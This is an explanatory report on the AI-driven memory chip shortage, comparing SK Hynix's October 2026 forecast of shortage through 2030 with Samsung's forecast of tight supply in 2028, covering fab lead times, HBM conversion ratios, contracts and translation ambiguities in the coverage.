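# How long the AI memory shortage will last: the October 2026 forecasts of SK Hynix (2030) and Samsung (2028)

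## How a memory shortage begins and ends

Memory chips hold the data and programs a computer is using, and since late 2025 their makers have been unable to fill their customers' orders. The two largest makers, both South Korean, gave investors their forecasts for the shortage in October 2026. SK Hynix said on 28 October that supply would fall short of demand through 2030, and Samsung Electronics said the next day that supply would still be tight in 2028. Comparing these forecasts requires knowing how producers raise output, why that takes years, and what they count as demand.

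### DRAM, HBM and NAND

DRAM is the fast working memory of computers, phones and servers. It holds the data the processor is using and loses it when the power goes off. NAND, the flash memory in solid-state drives, is slower but keeps data without power. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a form of DRAM in which chips are stacked and placed beside an AI processor, where they can transfer data faster and with less energy than ordinary memory modules. All other DRAM, such as the DDR5 in servers and PCs, is called conventional DRAM.

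Samsung took 37.8% of the world's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, SK Hynix 28.7% and the American company Micron 20.6%, according to figures from the market researcher TrendForce in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). China's CXMT came fourth with about 9%, according to the research firm Counterpoint, cited in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). SK Hynix leads in HBM, with 50% of the market in the second quarter, ahead of Samsung at 33% and Micron at 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*. The three companies also make NAND, where the Chinese producer YMTC has a rising share, according to *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* from the Washington think tank CSIS.

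AI servers need all of these. They use HBM because memory speed often limits the speed of the whole machine. A language model reads a large part of its stored parameters for roughly every word it produces. CSIS reports that a single Nvidia processor could carry 384 gigabytes of HBM by 2027, which is as much DRAM as 32 phones with 12 gigabytes each.

AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks and run other software, add to demand for conventional DRAM because much of their work runs on ordinary central processors (CPUs) rather than AI accelerators (GPUs). Cloud AI systems are moving from one CPU for every four GPUs to one for every two, and may reach one-to-one, according to Counterpoint figures reported by 凤凰网. Each CPU socket in Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack comes with 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation. Agents also accumulate records that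 must be stored, which adds to demand for NAND. In *$MU Micron Technology Q3 2026 Earnings Conference Call*, Micron's chief executive and its finance chief, Mehrotra and Murphy (2026), described whole racks of storage for this purpose and expected data centres to take more than twice as many bits of DRAM and NAND in 2026 as in 2024. Estimates cited by CSIS put data centres' share of 2026's memory chips at between 50% and 70%.

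### Three ways to make more bits

The industry measures output in bits, because the capacity of a chip changes from one generation to the next. Bit growth is the yearly increase in the total number of bits that producers make or customers demand. In December 2025, Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) put the industry's growth in DRAM bit shipments for 2026 at around 20%, and by June the company had raised this to the low to mid-20s. Revenue is a poor guide to bit growth because it also depends on prices. Micron's DRAM revenue rose 67% in one quarter of spring 2026, while its bit shipments rose by a few per cent. Mehrotra and Murphy attributed nearly all of the revenue increase to prices, which rose by a little over 60%.

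The biggest step a producer can take is to build a new fab, or chip factory. The scarce part is the clean room, the dust-free hall that houses the production equipment. *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, published by the Canadian policy institute CIGI, estimates that a fab takes two years or more to build and equip. Micron's schedule suggests it can take longer than two years. Construction of its second Idaho fab starts in 2026, with the first wafers (the silicon discs that carry the chips) due in late 2028 and full production later. Work on its first New York fab began in January 2026, but the fab will not add supply until 2030. Mehrotra and Murphy blamed long timelines on slow construction, a lack of skilled tradespeople, permits and the need for more electric power.

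Producers can shorten the wait a little by using clean rooms that already exist. Micron bought a site in Taiwan that already had one and expects meaningful shipments from it by mid-2027. Some producers are converting NAND clean rooms to DRAM, which eases the DRAM shortage but worsens the NAND shortage. Existing clean rooms still need machines, and Mike Howard, who follows the memory market at the research firm TechInsights, says equipment deliveries and the conversion of existing lines also take years.

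A producer can also move to a finer manufacturing process, which packs more bits onto each wafer. This mostly uses existing buildings, so it raises output sooner. Micron's newest DRAM process, 1-gamma, was still ramping up in December 2025, and Micron expected it to supply most of the company's DRAM bits in the second half of 2026. The ramp-up therefore takes about a year once production has begun, after years of development. Micron's next process should enter volume production in the second half of 2027. According to Mehrotra and Murphy, process changes now bring slower bit growth than they used to, so producers need more wafers and more clean-room space for the same increase in bits.

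Finally, manufacturers can raise yield, the share of finished chips that work. Engineers do this over months by finding and removing faults, and they need no new building. Micron began to ship HBM4, the current generation, in March 2026, and by June S&P Global (2026) had noted yield gains ahead of expectations. Yield matters more in HBM than elsewhere because one bad layer can spoil a stack. To use invented numbers, if each of twelve layers has a 98% chance of being sound, 78% of stacks will work. If the chance rises to 99%, 89% will work, which increases output by 13%. But yield has a limit, and a mature product has little room left to improve.

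Because of these three lead times, a producer can still change next year's output through its processes and yield, but its 2028 output depends heavily on buildings that were under way by 2026.

### The conversion ratio

HBM and conventional DRAM compete for the same production lines, and HBM uses far more capacity per bit. The conversion ratio is the number of conventional bits a producer gives up to make one bit of HBM. Micron put it at three to one against DDR5 and said that it rises with each generation of HBM. S&P Global's figure of "more than three times" also comes from a Micron executive, so it does not independently confirm the ratio. Samsung expects the coming HBM4E and HBM5 to raise the ratio further (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "메모리 공급난 2028년에도 지속"…HBM4E·HBM5도 변수*).

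For example, a producer might run 100 wafers, each able to yield one unit of conventional bits, and move 10 of them to HBM at a ratio of three.

- The 90 wafers that stay on conventional DRAM yield 90 units.
- The 10 wafers on HBM yield 10 ÷ 3, or about 3.3 units.
- The total is 93.3 units, a fall of about 6.7%.

The fab is as busy as before. To get back to 100 units with the same split, the producer would need about 7% more wafers, and therefore more clean-room space. In general, moving a share *s* of wafers at a ratio *r* cuts total bits by *s* × (1 − 1/*r*), so at a ratio of four the same move would cut them by 7.5%. Whatever the ratio, buyers of conventional DRAM lose the full 10%.

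Producers could move wafers back from HBM to conventional DRAM, which would raise the total number of bits they make. Leaving costs aside, a wafer of HBM earns more than a wafer of DDR5 only while an HBM bit sells for over three times the price of a DDR5 bit, and in 2026 conventional DRAM prices rose more than HBM prices. In the third quarter HBM revenue was almost double that of a year earlier, yet its share of all DRAM revenue fell, according to Counterpoint's figures in 凤凰网. In the second quarter SK Hynix's revenue grew 37.9%, compared with 63.4% at Samsung. Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) attributed SK Hynix's weaker price growth to the large share of HBM in its shipments. Moving wafers back would take time because customers commit to HBM well in advance. Micron, for example, had agreed prices and volumes for all of its 2026 HBM before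 the year began.

### What counts as a shortage

A shortage exists when customers want more memory at current prices than producers can deliver. In this industry, "demand" can mean either what customers request or what they receive, and in 2026 the two differ widely. Micron's customers get about 50% of the DRAM they request, the head of its Japanese subsidiary said in November, according to EconoTimes' *Micron Memory Japan President Says DRAM Market Will Tighten Further in 2027-2028* (2026). Micron's forecast of 20% growth in industry shipments, by contrast, counts only chips that producers can deliver. Treating shipment growth as demand growth therefore makes supply and demand appear balanced every year, however many orders go unfilled.

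Samsung relied on customers' requests when it warned in April 2026 that the gap would widen in 2027. A Samsung memory executive based that statement solely on "the demand currently received" for the year, Cyprus Mail reported. Requests can overstate demand, because a buyer who expects to get half of an order has a reason to ask for double. CIGI also mentions reports of hoarding by both street traders and large manufacturers. So a fill rate of 50% does not show that customers would use twice the memory they receive. Contracts that oblige customers to pay for agreed volumes are firmer evidence of demand.

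How much memory buyers request also depends on price. TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* reports that by the third quarter of 2026 buyers were switching to lower-capacity modules to stay within their budgets. In December, Evertiq reported TrendForce's view that PC and smartphone makers were close to the highest memory costs they could absorb. Shoppers have reacted more slowly. CSIS notes that the American retailer Best Buy told investors its customers were still buying laptops at the higher prices.

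Even the richest buyers, hyperscalers such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft that run very large data centres, may reach a limit. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) forecasts that the major cloud companies' capital spending, which covers buildings and equipment, will grow by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, while memory's share of it rises from 47% in 2026 to 68% in 2027. If their total spending in 2025 is set at 100, it reaches 198 in 2026 and 297 in 2027, of which memory takes 93 and then 202. The amount left for processors, buildings, power and everything else would fall from 105 to 95, even though the total budget grows by half. These companies seem unlikely to buy that much memory without more equipment to use it in, so either their budgets will grow faster than TrendForce expects or they will cut some of their memory orders.

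### How shortages end

Suppose customers ask for 120 units of memory at today's price and producers can deliver 100. Supply closes the gap only if it grows faster than requests. If both grow by 20% a year, the gap widens from 20 units to 24 after one year. If supply grows by 30% a year and requests by 20%, supply catches up after a little over two years. In September 2026, Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, attributed the persistent tightness to a difference between the growth rates of supply and demand, according to 鲍's *美光电话会*.

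Weaker demand can end a shortage much faster than new fabs can. If AI companies postpone data centres, or buyers stop ordering more than they need, the 20-unit shortfall can disappear in a few months.

Higher prices are the least comfortable way to end a shortage. Producers raise the price until customers for 20 units give up. Strictly speaking, the shortage is then over, because everyone who will pay the going price can buy memory. But producers have made no extra chips, and a phone maker that dropped its cheapest model is unlikely to think the market is back to normal. The end of a shortage and a fall in prices are therefore separate events that may come years apart. In 2026, price increases could not remove all the excess demand, because long-term agreements capped prices on nearly half of purchase volumes, according to a TrendForce estimate reported by Evertiq. Producers have to ration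 memory when a cap holds the price down.

Memory shortages have tended to end in a glut. In the usual cycle, prices spike, manufacturers overinvest, the new supply floods the market, prices crash, and manufacturers pull back until the next spike (Fortune, 2026). Fab lead times explain much of this. Producers respond to the same high prices by building at the same time, and the chips arrive together two or more years later, whatever has happened to demand. Customers who stocked up while memory was scarce then use up their stocks before buying more. In the first quarter of 2023, near the bottom of the last cycle, there were 31 weeks of memory in inventory, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®* (2025). Conditions were back to normal by 2024, and in November 2025 TechInsights was reporting a major shortage. Producers remember the gluts, and the market researcher IDC (2026) lists their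 deliberate restraint in adding supply, along with AI demand, among the causes of the present shortage. IDC also warns that the conditions behind the boom will not last indefinitely.

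## What the two companies said about 2028 and 2030

In late October 2026, headlines presented both companies' forecasts as end dates for the shortage. The executives had been less definite, and readers abroad saw much of what they said in translation.

### SK Hynix on 28 October

SK Hynix published its third-quarter results and held its analyst call on 28 October. On the call, finance chief Kim Woo-hyun said that memory supply could not keep up with demand and that the company expected this to continue to 2030, because finer processes are getting harder to introduce and new fabs take years to build. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) contains a Chinese translation of the call. The company made the same forecast in its results release, according to *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元* (杨, 2026).

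English-language reports differed on whether SK Hynix expected the shortage to last "until" or "through" 2030. Xinhua's *SK hynix smashes records in Q3 revenue, profit amid global AI boom* (2026) used "until", and Nam's Korea Times report, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (2026), used "through". Ganglani's *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (2026) used "until" in the headline and "through" in the text. The two readings could differ by up to a year, because a shortage that lasts until 2030 may be over when that year begins, while one that lasts through 2030 includes the whole year. The Korean and Chinese words behind these translations (까지 and 至) mark a limit, and whether the limit is included depends partly on context.

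SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, had been clearer in August. After a groundbreaking ceremony in Indiana, he told reporters that nobody knew exactly how long the shortage would last, but that the company expected it to run through the end of 2030. This account is second-hand, from Borecraft's *SK hynix CEO says the memory shortage runs through the end* (2026), a blog's summary of a report by the Korean news agency Newsis. Still, it makes "through 2030" the better translation.

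Reporters also differed over how sure the company was. Ganglani wrote that the shortage "could persist", while MarketWatch's *SK Hynix delivered on third-quarter results* (2026) reported SK Hynix as saying that it "will last". Kim had described the forecast as an expectation, and the call had opened with the usual warning that forward-looking statements may change.

SK Hynix's forecast also extends beyond the orders it described. Long-term agreements (LTAs), supply contracts that usually run five years, cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. 董 reported that managers said DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029, counting volumes still under negotiation. They gave no such figure for 2030. Some five-year contracts presumably run into 2030, but the forecast for that year depends more on the company's view of the market than the forecast for earlier years does.

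### Samsung on 29 October

Samsung held its call the next morning. According to 권, who quoted the sentence in Korean, Samsung said that, taking the opinions of various market research firms together, it expected "this tight supply situation" to continue in 2028 as well. The phrase about the year literally means "in the case of 2028 too".

By saying "too", Samsung added 2028 to the years in which it expected supply to be tight, and left open what would happen afterwards. It attributed this outlook to the research firms, but the reports name none of them, so outsiders cannot check which forecasts it used or how widely they varied. Samsung itself explained why the industry would struggle to produce many more bits in 2028, citing fab lead times and the demands of newer HBM.

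News reports left out much of this. 권 opened the report by saying the shortage would last "2028년까지", which can mean either until or through 2028. The same phrase is in the headline of 이 (2026), *삼성전자 "내년 실적 올해 넘는다"…HBM 완판에 2028년까지 공급난 전망*. An English reader who sees "until 2028" could easily conclude that Samsung expected relief that year, but the company had said nearly the opposite. The Irish Times' headline, *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening* (2026), gave no year. Fortune's *AI's insatiable appetite for chips helps Samsung rake in a record* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that supply would lag through 2027.

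Samsung may have given the earlier year because of the order of the call. In the prepared remarks, its finance and memory chiefs forecast only as far as 2027, when they expected memory demand to far exceed supply. The sentence about 2028 therefore seems to have come later, in answer to an analyst's question.

Samsung's use of "tight" instead of "shortage" probably doesn't reflect a difference of opinion with SK Hynix. "Tight" is the weaker word, since buyers in a tight market may still get everything they order if they pay enough. But Samsung was describing a continuation of conditions in 2027, and in July it had already used "shortage" about 2028.

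### What Samsung said about 2029

In the reported remarks from its October call, Samsung did not say what year the shortage would end and gave no forecast for 2029 or later. It mentioned 2030 only in connection with contracts. It aims to commit 60% to 70% of that year's production capacity to long-term agreements, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*.

Three months earlier, on Samsung's July call, an analyst from KB Securities asked whether the shortage would continue into the next year and what the company expected of memory demand in the medium to long term. Kim Jaejune, who heads memory sales, answered that the shortage would persist through 2028. Kim added, "Beyond 2029, it is hard to say because of more limited visibility" (English transcript, Samsung Electronics, 2026). Taken literally, the answer does not cover 2029 itself, though Kim probably meant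 2029 onwards. On either reading, Samsung made no forecast for 2029.

So 2028 is the furthest year Samsung was willing to discuss. The company did not give it as an end date, which would have meant predicting that supply would catch up in 2029.

The same caution applies to SK Hynix's 2030 forecast. In August Kwak argued that any downturn would be milder than in past cycles, because producers increasingly make AI memory to individual customers' specifications. Borecraft reported that Kwak thought demand might soften moderately or flatten to planned levels, and was not worried about the period after 2030. These remarks come closer to giving an end date than anything Samsung said, but Kwak did not say that a downturn would start in 2031.

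The two forecasts are therefore compatible, because a shortage that lasts through 2030 would include the 2028 shortage Samsung expects. They would conflict only if Samsung expected supply to catch up in 2029 or 2030, which it has not said. In the reported statements, neither company explained the two-year gap. Kim Jaejune's remark about limited visibility comes closest to explaining it, but it predates both October calls.

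### "Before 2028" or "through 2028"

The July call also produced a translation problem that affects Samsung's forecast. In the English transcript, Kim said a significant increase in supply was unlikely "through 2028". Asiae's *[Conference Call] Samsung Electronics*, a report from a Korean business newspaper, used "before 2028" instead, although its headline had the shortage lasting "Through 2028". The Korean headline of 이데일리's *메모리 공급, 수요에 크게 못 미쳐…28년까지 큰 폭 공급확대 기대 어려워* (2026) again used the ambiguous 까지.

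Large amounts of new memory could arrive during 2028 on the "before" version, but not until 2029 at the earliest on the "through" version. Samsung's October comments support the later date, because the company expected the industry to spend much more on plant and equipment in 2027 but thought this would add little to bit production in 2028.

The two English versions also differ on how long a new fab takes to go from the start of construction to wafer production. The figure is more than three years in the transcript and more than three and a half in Asiae. A fab begun in the month of the call would therefore produce its first wafers no earlier than the middle of 2029 by the transcript's figure, or the start of 2030 by Asiae's.

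### How the forecasts moved in a year

In October 2025, both companies' forecasts looked less far ahead. Samsung said customers would want more in 2026 than it could supply, even with added capacity and maximum production, Asiae reported. SK Hynix expected HBM supply to stay tight through 2027, according to Asiae's *[Conference Call] SK Hynix* (2025).

In April 2026, Samsung warned about 2027 (Cyprus Mail, *Samsung reports record profit as chip income jumps 49 fold*, 2026), looking a year further ahead than before. By July it was speaking about 2028.

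| Date | Company | Furthest year forecast | Product covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2025 | SK Hynix | 2027 | HBM |
| 30 October 2025 | Samsung | 2026 | Not named in the sentence reported |
| April 2026 | Samsung | 2027 | Memory |
| 30 July 2026 | Samsung | 2028 | Memory |
| 27 August 2026 | SK Hynix | 2030 | Memory |
| 28 October 2026 | SK Hynix | 2030 | Memory |
| 29 October 2026 | Samsung | 2028 | Memory (DRAM only in one report) |

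The last year in Samsung's forecasts may simply follow its order book, moving later as customers ask for memory further ahead. The April and July statements fit this explanation well, since Samsung based both on customers' requests. In July, Kim also said AI developers were sharing their longer-term forecasts and asking for supply over several years.

Samsung's October forecast is harder to explain by its orders. In July, Samsung had finished agreements with its five largest data-centre customers and was close to finishing five more. 권 reported that by October it had signed ten large customers and was negotiating with another ten. Samsung had said in July that these contracts run for five years, with a yearly option to add another, so those signed in 2026 should last until 2031. If the forecast depended only on orders, it should have moved to 2029 or later. It stayed at 2028, and Samsung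 now cited market research firms for that year instead of its own customers, as it had in July.

Other factors may also have affected which year Samsung named. Companies usually discuss the coming year in their autumn results, and the July answer followed a question that asked for a longer view. Four statements are too few to separate these explanations. Orders probably helped move the year from 2026 to 2028, but the number of contracts is a poor guide to which year Samsung will name next.

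The latest year in SK Hynix's shortage forecasts moved from 2027 to 2030 in ten months. The 2025 forecast was about HBM, while the 2026 forecasts were about memory in general, so this three-year difference does not measure how much the company's view of any one product changed.

### Which memory, and whose supply

The SK Hynix forecast for 2030 covers the whole memory market. 杨 put it under a heading about that market, and Kim Woo-hyun followed it on the call with separate 2027 growth figures for DRAM and NAND. The company's statements about orders were narrower, as managers described DRAM and HBM as sold out through 2029 but did not include NAND.

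A headline also broadened a claim about demand. Asked about HBM, managers said that customers wanted more than twice what the company could supply. The headline in 董 put demand at twice supply without mentioning that the figure was for HBM. The HBM figure does not measure demand across the whole market, let alone demand in 2030.

Samsung's statement about 2028 followed a remark about demand for memory in general, but 凤凰网's *三星2027年HBM产能全售罄，预计2028年DRAM供应紧张* (2026) reported it as a forecast for DRAM. That reading may come from Samsung's supporting argument, part of which concerned the conversion ratio between HBM and conventional DRAM, which does not apply to NAND. In July, however, Samsung had said that customers wanted more of both DRAM and NAND, and that its long-term agreements would cover both. It is therefore safer to read the statement as being about memory in general, although Samsung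 gave more reasons to expect tight supply of DRAM than of NAND. Neither company gave a separate final year for NAND.

The companies also switched between describing their own supply and the industry's. Samsung said in April that "our supply" fell far short of demand, while in July Kim spoke of the supply available in the industry. SK Hynix's statement that its DRAM is sold out through 2029 covers only one producer. Its customers could still buy memory elsewhere if Samsung, Micron or CXMT had chips to spare, so the forecast of a general shortage through 2030 also depends on how much those competitors build.

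## SK Hynix's case for a shortage through 2030

In its forecast, SK Hynix assumes that AI data centres will need more memory every year until at least 2030 and that producers will not be able to increase supply fast enough. Chief executive Kwak Noh-jung had gone further in July, telling Reuters that the 2027 shortage would be the worst in the industry's history and that demand would exceed production capacity even after 2030, according to *곽노정 "2027년 메모리 공급난 역대 최악"…美·日·동남아 팹 검토* (권, 2026).

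### Data-centre growth

According to 董's transcript of the October call, finance chief Kim Woo-hyun began by arguing that AI raises productivity and earns revenue in software development, customer service and search, and that growing use leads companies to build more infrastructure. *SK海力士财报会实录* (刘, 2026) reports that when asked whether this could last, managers replied that AI spending had already brought cloud companies revenue, orders and paying users.

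Kim cited forecasts from unnamed market research firms that in 2027 cloud companies' capital spending would grow by more than 60% worldwide and their secured power capacity by more than 100%. Kim also said the market for AI data-centre infrastructure would grow by about 40% a year to 2030, but neither transcript gives a source for that number. According to Nam and 杨, the results release forecast only steady growth in that market.

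The spending forecast is slightly above TrendForce's forecast of 50% growth in the major cloud companies' budgets in 2027. The power forecast matters because a data centre cannot use memory until it has electricity. But a company that has secured power still needs a working data centre, and Ganglani listed bottlenecks in data-centre construction among the reasons investors feared a slowdown. Secured power could therefore double in 2027 without memory orders doubling.

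Only the 40% figure extends to 2030, and it is weak evidence about memory demand. A market that grows by 40% a year nearly quadruples between 2026 and 2030, but this one presumably includes spending on processors and buildings, and higher memory prices alone would make it larger. When SK Hynix approved two new fabs in August, it cited a forecast by the research firm Omdia that memory demand (DRAM and NAND combined) would grow by 19% a year through 2030, according to ANI's *SK hynix commits $39.42B for AI memory chip fabs* (2026). At that rate, demand would double in four years.

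Omdia's 19% is lower than the DRAM growth SK Hynix expects in 2027. Kim forecast growth in the mid-20s percent for DRAM and the high teens for NAND, about the same as in 2026, and described this as the demand the industry could meet. So these are forecasts of shipments. Supply that grows faster than requests should eventually catch up with them.

Supply could still take until 2030 to catch up with requests for DRAM. In an example with invented numbers, if requests exceeded supply by 20% at the end of 2026, then grew by 19% a year while supply grew by 25%, supply would catch up in the autumn of 2030. The date is very sensitive to the growth rates. If supply grew by 30% a year, it would catch up in early 2029, and at 22%, in 2034. SK Hynix's reported remarks don't include the size of the current gap across all DRAM or the yearly growth in requests, so outsiders cannot reproduce its forecast.

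### More kinds of buyers

A few technology giants paid for the first phase of AI investment, and the shortage could end quickly if two or three of them cut spending. SK Hynix responds that ordinary firms and governments have begun to invest too. Kim expected AI infrastructure to keep growing strongly even if some companies adjusted their plans, and managers said the wider range of buyers would offset a slowdown at any one buyer.

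The 2030 forecast depends on demand from new buyers, because hyperscalers have not yet set their budgets for 2029 and 2030. But SK Hynix gave no figure for how much of its demand comes from these buyers. Their demand may also not be independent of the hyperscalers', since many firms rent computing power from hyperscalers instead of buying servers, and their AI spending then reaches SK Hynix as hyperscaler orders.

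Kim expected AI for businesses and consumers to lead demand in the short term, with self-driving cars and robots adding to it later. The company gave no dates or volumes for cars and robots, so their contribution before 2030 cannot be checked.

SK Hynix expects PC and phone shipments to fall because memory is scarce and expensive, and expects demand from data centres to more than make up for the loss. This arguably strengthens the company's case for a long shortage, because some of the PC and phone makers that have already cut back on memory would presumably buy more if prices fell, absorbing part of any new supply.

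### What "sold out through 2029" includes

SK Hynix's orders are better evidence than market forecasts, although its "sold out" total includes volumes that customers are still negotiating. Signed contracts cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, but 권 and 박 (2026) did not report a share for 2029 in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*.

Managers said that the volumes under negotiation came from customers' specific purchase plans and were very likely to become orders. That may be right, but a customer can change a plan at little cost. Readers of the coverage could easily miss the difference between plans and contracts. *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판"* (박, 2026) quoted the company as saying that it was sold out through 2029 "considering LTAs". That sounds as if contracts covered everything, though the article later separated contracts from expected demand.

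SK Hynix does not intend to put all of its output under long contracts. 박 reported that the company would keep the contracted share at a similar level in later years and use the remaining capacity flexibly as the market changed. So a large part of the 2028 and 2029 output that SK Hynix calls sold out is not under long contracts. The company expects to sell it easily, at prices not yet set. HBM sales for 2027 are more certain, because SK Hynix has already agreed volumes and prices with its main customers.

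The company's earlier claims to be sold out covered much shorter periods. In 2024 Kwak said HBM was sold out for that year and almost sold out for the next, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Invests 103 Trillion Won Over 5 Years*. In October 2025, managers said on a call that customers had taken virtually all of the company's 2026 capacity, according to a summary in Alpha Spread's *SK Hynix Inc*. Even if both claims were accurate, they are weak evidence of how well SK Hynix can judge orders three years ahead.

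### Requests for twice the supply

SK Hynix managers said HBM customers wanted more than twice what the company could supply at the time. Its supply was still growing, so the ratio of requests to supply would fall over the following months if requests stayed the same.

Double ordering could also inflate the gap, since a buyer can ask all three HBM makers for more than it needs and SK Hynix sees only the request it receives. But double ordering would explain the whole gap only if customers were asking for at least twice what they would really buy. If they were asking for one and a half times as much, the HBM shortage would be smaller than it looks, but real demand would still be a third above supply.

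Very large requests can be far from becoming purchases. In October 2025, SK Hynix signed a letter of intent to supply HBM for Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. According to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025), SK Hynix said OpenAI's request was more than twice the world's HBM production capacity, measured in wafers. A letter of intent normally does not oblige anyone to buy. If a producer counted such requests in full as demand, one project could make demand appear to be more than twice the world's capacity.

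SK Hynix says it does not take forecasts at face value. Asked about overproduction, managers said they also check customers' financial health, their ability to raise money, and whether the rest of their supply chain is ready, 권 reported. Signed agreements also require deposits. These checks should catch a customer that cannot pay or has nowhere to put the memory, but they are less likely to catch a rich hyperscaler that orders more than it needs. In the reported remarks, SK Hynix did not estimate how much double ordering adds to the requests it receives.

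Customers' inventories would help show whether they are hoarding, since buyers who receive more memory than they use must store the excess. In October 2025 SK Hynix described its customers' DRAM inventories as extremely low, which suggests that they were not hoarding then. But that was early in the shortage, and it doesn't show whether they hoarded in 2026.

### From 12-layer to 8-layer HBM

Before the October call, the media reported that Nvidia was lowering its speed requirement for HBM4 and replacing some 12-layer stacks with 8-layer ones, which have a third fewer memory chips. One objection to SK Hynix's forecast is that if each AI processor needs a third less HBM, demand will grow more slowly than the company expects, and its lead in building tall stacks will be worth less.

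SK Hynix acknowledged that some customers, which it did not name, were moving to HBM stacks with fewer layers, and called this evidence of the shortage. Managers said customers cannot get enough HBM, so they spread what they can get over more processors. For example, 1,200 memory chips make 100 stacks of 12 layers or 150 stacks of 8. SK Hynix sells the same number of chips either way, but the customer can build 50% more processors with the 8-layer stacks.

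Managers also said that the change would probably come with a new generation. A customer might go from 12 layers of HBM4 to 8 layers of HBM4E, but each HBM4E chip holds more data, which would offset much of the reduction. Each chip would have to hold 50% more to offset all of it. If each held a third more, the new stack would have 89% of the old one's capacity. SK Hynix said it had already included the possible change in its supply plans and had not lowered its long-term HBM forecast.

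The change also affects costs. Every stack sits on a base die, a chip that connects it to the processor, so more stacks need more base dies and more packaging. Managers replied that profit depends on contract terms, yields and costs as well as the number of layers. They expected HBM revenue and profit to rise strongly in 2027.

This reply works as long as HBM is scarce, because SK Hynix can then sell every chip it makes, whatever the stack height. It is weaker for 2029 and 2030, because engineers who design processors and software around less memory may not go back to 12 layers when supply improves, which would keep demand per processor lower. Shorter stacks also waste fewer chips. If each layer has a 98% chance of working, as in the earlier example, 85% of 8-layer stacks work, compared with 78% of 12-layer stacks. The same wafers would yield about 8% more usable HBM, which would ease the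 shortage slightly.

### Why new fabs add less memory than expected

SK Hynix is building several fabs at once, so analysts asked on the call whether this would cause the next glut. Managers answered that supply does not rise in proportion to investment or the number of fabs, citing the growing share of HBM and the limits of finer processes. Kim said that part of the money was going to new technology and more valuable products instead of extra capacity, according to 정 and 황 (2026), in *[IR] SK하닉 "신규 팹 건설 일정 앞당겨…클린룸, 단계별 오픈"*.

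A new fab adds less memory if it makes HBM, which needs more wafers per bit than conventional DRAM. Suppose a producer makes conventional DRAM on 100 wafers and builds a fab with room for 20 more. Output rises by 20% if the new wafers also carry conventional DRAM, but by less than 7% if they carry HBM at Micron's conversion ratio of three to one. When it announced a new fab in 2024, SK Hynix put the ratio at two or more, which would give an increase of up to 10%.

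Higher yields can increase SK Hynix's supply only to a limited extent. Its HBM4 yield has passed the original target, and the company has set a higher one, but the yield of the older HBM3E already exceeds what it had expected for a mature product.

Supply can still jump when a new fab increases production. Kim forecast that SK Hynix's DRAM shipments would grow by about 25% in the last quarter of 2026, as production increased at its M15X fab and on its newest DRAM process. SK Hynix decided to build M15X in 2024, so the jump is consistent with the argument that construction is slow. Growth will come in steps, and the dates of the next steps are public.

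### The building schedule

SK Hynix's new Korean fabs are in Cheongju, where it already makes memory, and Yongin, where it plans a cluster of four. In Cheongju, M15X makes HBM, and M17 will make NAND, so M17 won't directly ease the DRAM shortage. Two of the Yongin fabs, Y1 and Y2, are for DRAM, including HBM.

| Fab | Product | Announced spending (won) | Construction starts | First clean room opens |
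|---|---|---|---|---|
| M15X | DRAM and HBM | 5.3 trillion for the fab; over 20 trillion in the long term | April 2024 | Already open; full capacity due by end of 2026 |
| Y1 | DRAM and HBM | 31 trillion, to December 2030 | Under way | February 2027 |
| M17 | NAND | 19.1 trillion, to April 2031 | February 2027 | December 2028 |
| Y2 | DRAM and HBM | 35.2 trillion, to October 2031 | July 2027 | June 2029 |

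If M15X reaches full capacity on time, it will have taken about 32 months from the start of construction. In 2024, SK Hynix planned to finish the building in November 2025, which leaves roughly 13 months for equipping it and raising production. Y2 will need 34 months just to get from board approval to its first clean room. If equipping that clean room and raising production there also take about 13 months, it will reach full output in the summer of 2030, and the rest of Y2 will follow later.

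Most of SK Hynix's new DRAM capacity before 2030 therefore has to come from Y1. The company has tried to speed up Y1 by adding 21.6 trillion won to the 9.4 trillion it announced in 2024 and moving the first clean room forward from May to February 2027, according to Asia Business Daily's *Another 21.6 Trillion Won Poured In*. The finished fab will have six clean rooms in two building shells, according to SK Hynix's newsroom. Asia Business Daily's *SK hynix to Begin Construction of Phase 2 of Yongin Fab 1* reported that the company planned to start the main structure of the second phase in August 2026. SK Hynix's schedules for M17 and Y2 each allow 22 or 23 months from groundbreaking to the first clean room, so at the same pace the second phase could be ready for equipment around the middle of 2028.

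HBM also needs packaging plants, because memory chips must be stacked before Nvidia can use them. In July, SK Hynix's board approved 7.09 trillion won to speed up a packaging plant in Cheongju, within a total budget of 19 trillion won, according to Wang's (2026) *SK Hynix speeds P&T7 cleanroom rollout, keeps overall budget at KRW19 trillion*.

Money does not seem to limit this programme. Ganglani reported that SK Hynix plans capital spending of at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion) in 2026, up from about 30 trillion in 2025. Its operating profit in the third quarter alone was 83.3 trillion won. Kim said spending would rise considerably in 2027 to pay for advanced equipment, the start of production at Y1 and more buildings in Korea and abroad, but did not give a figure.

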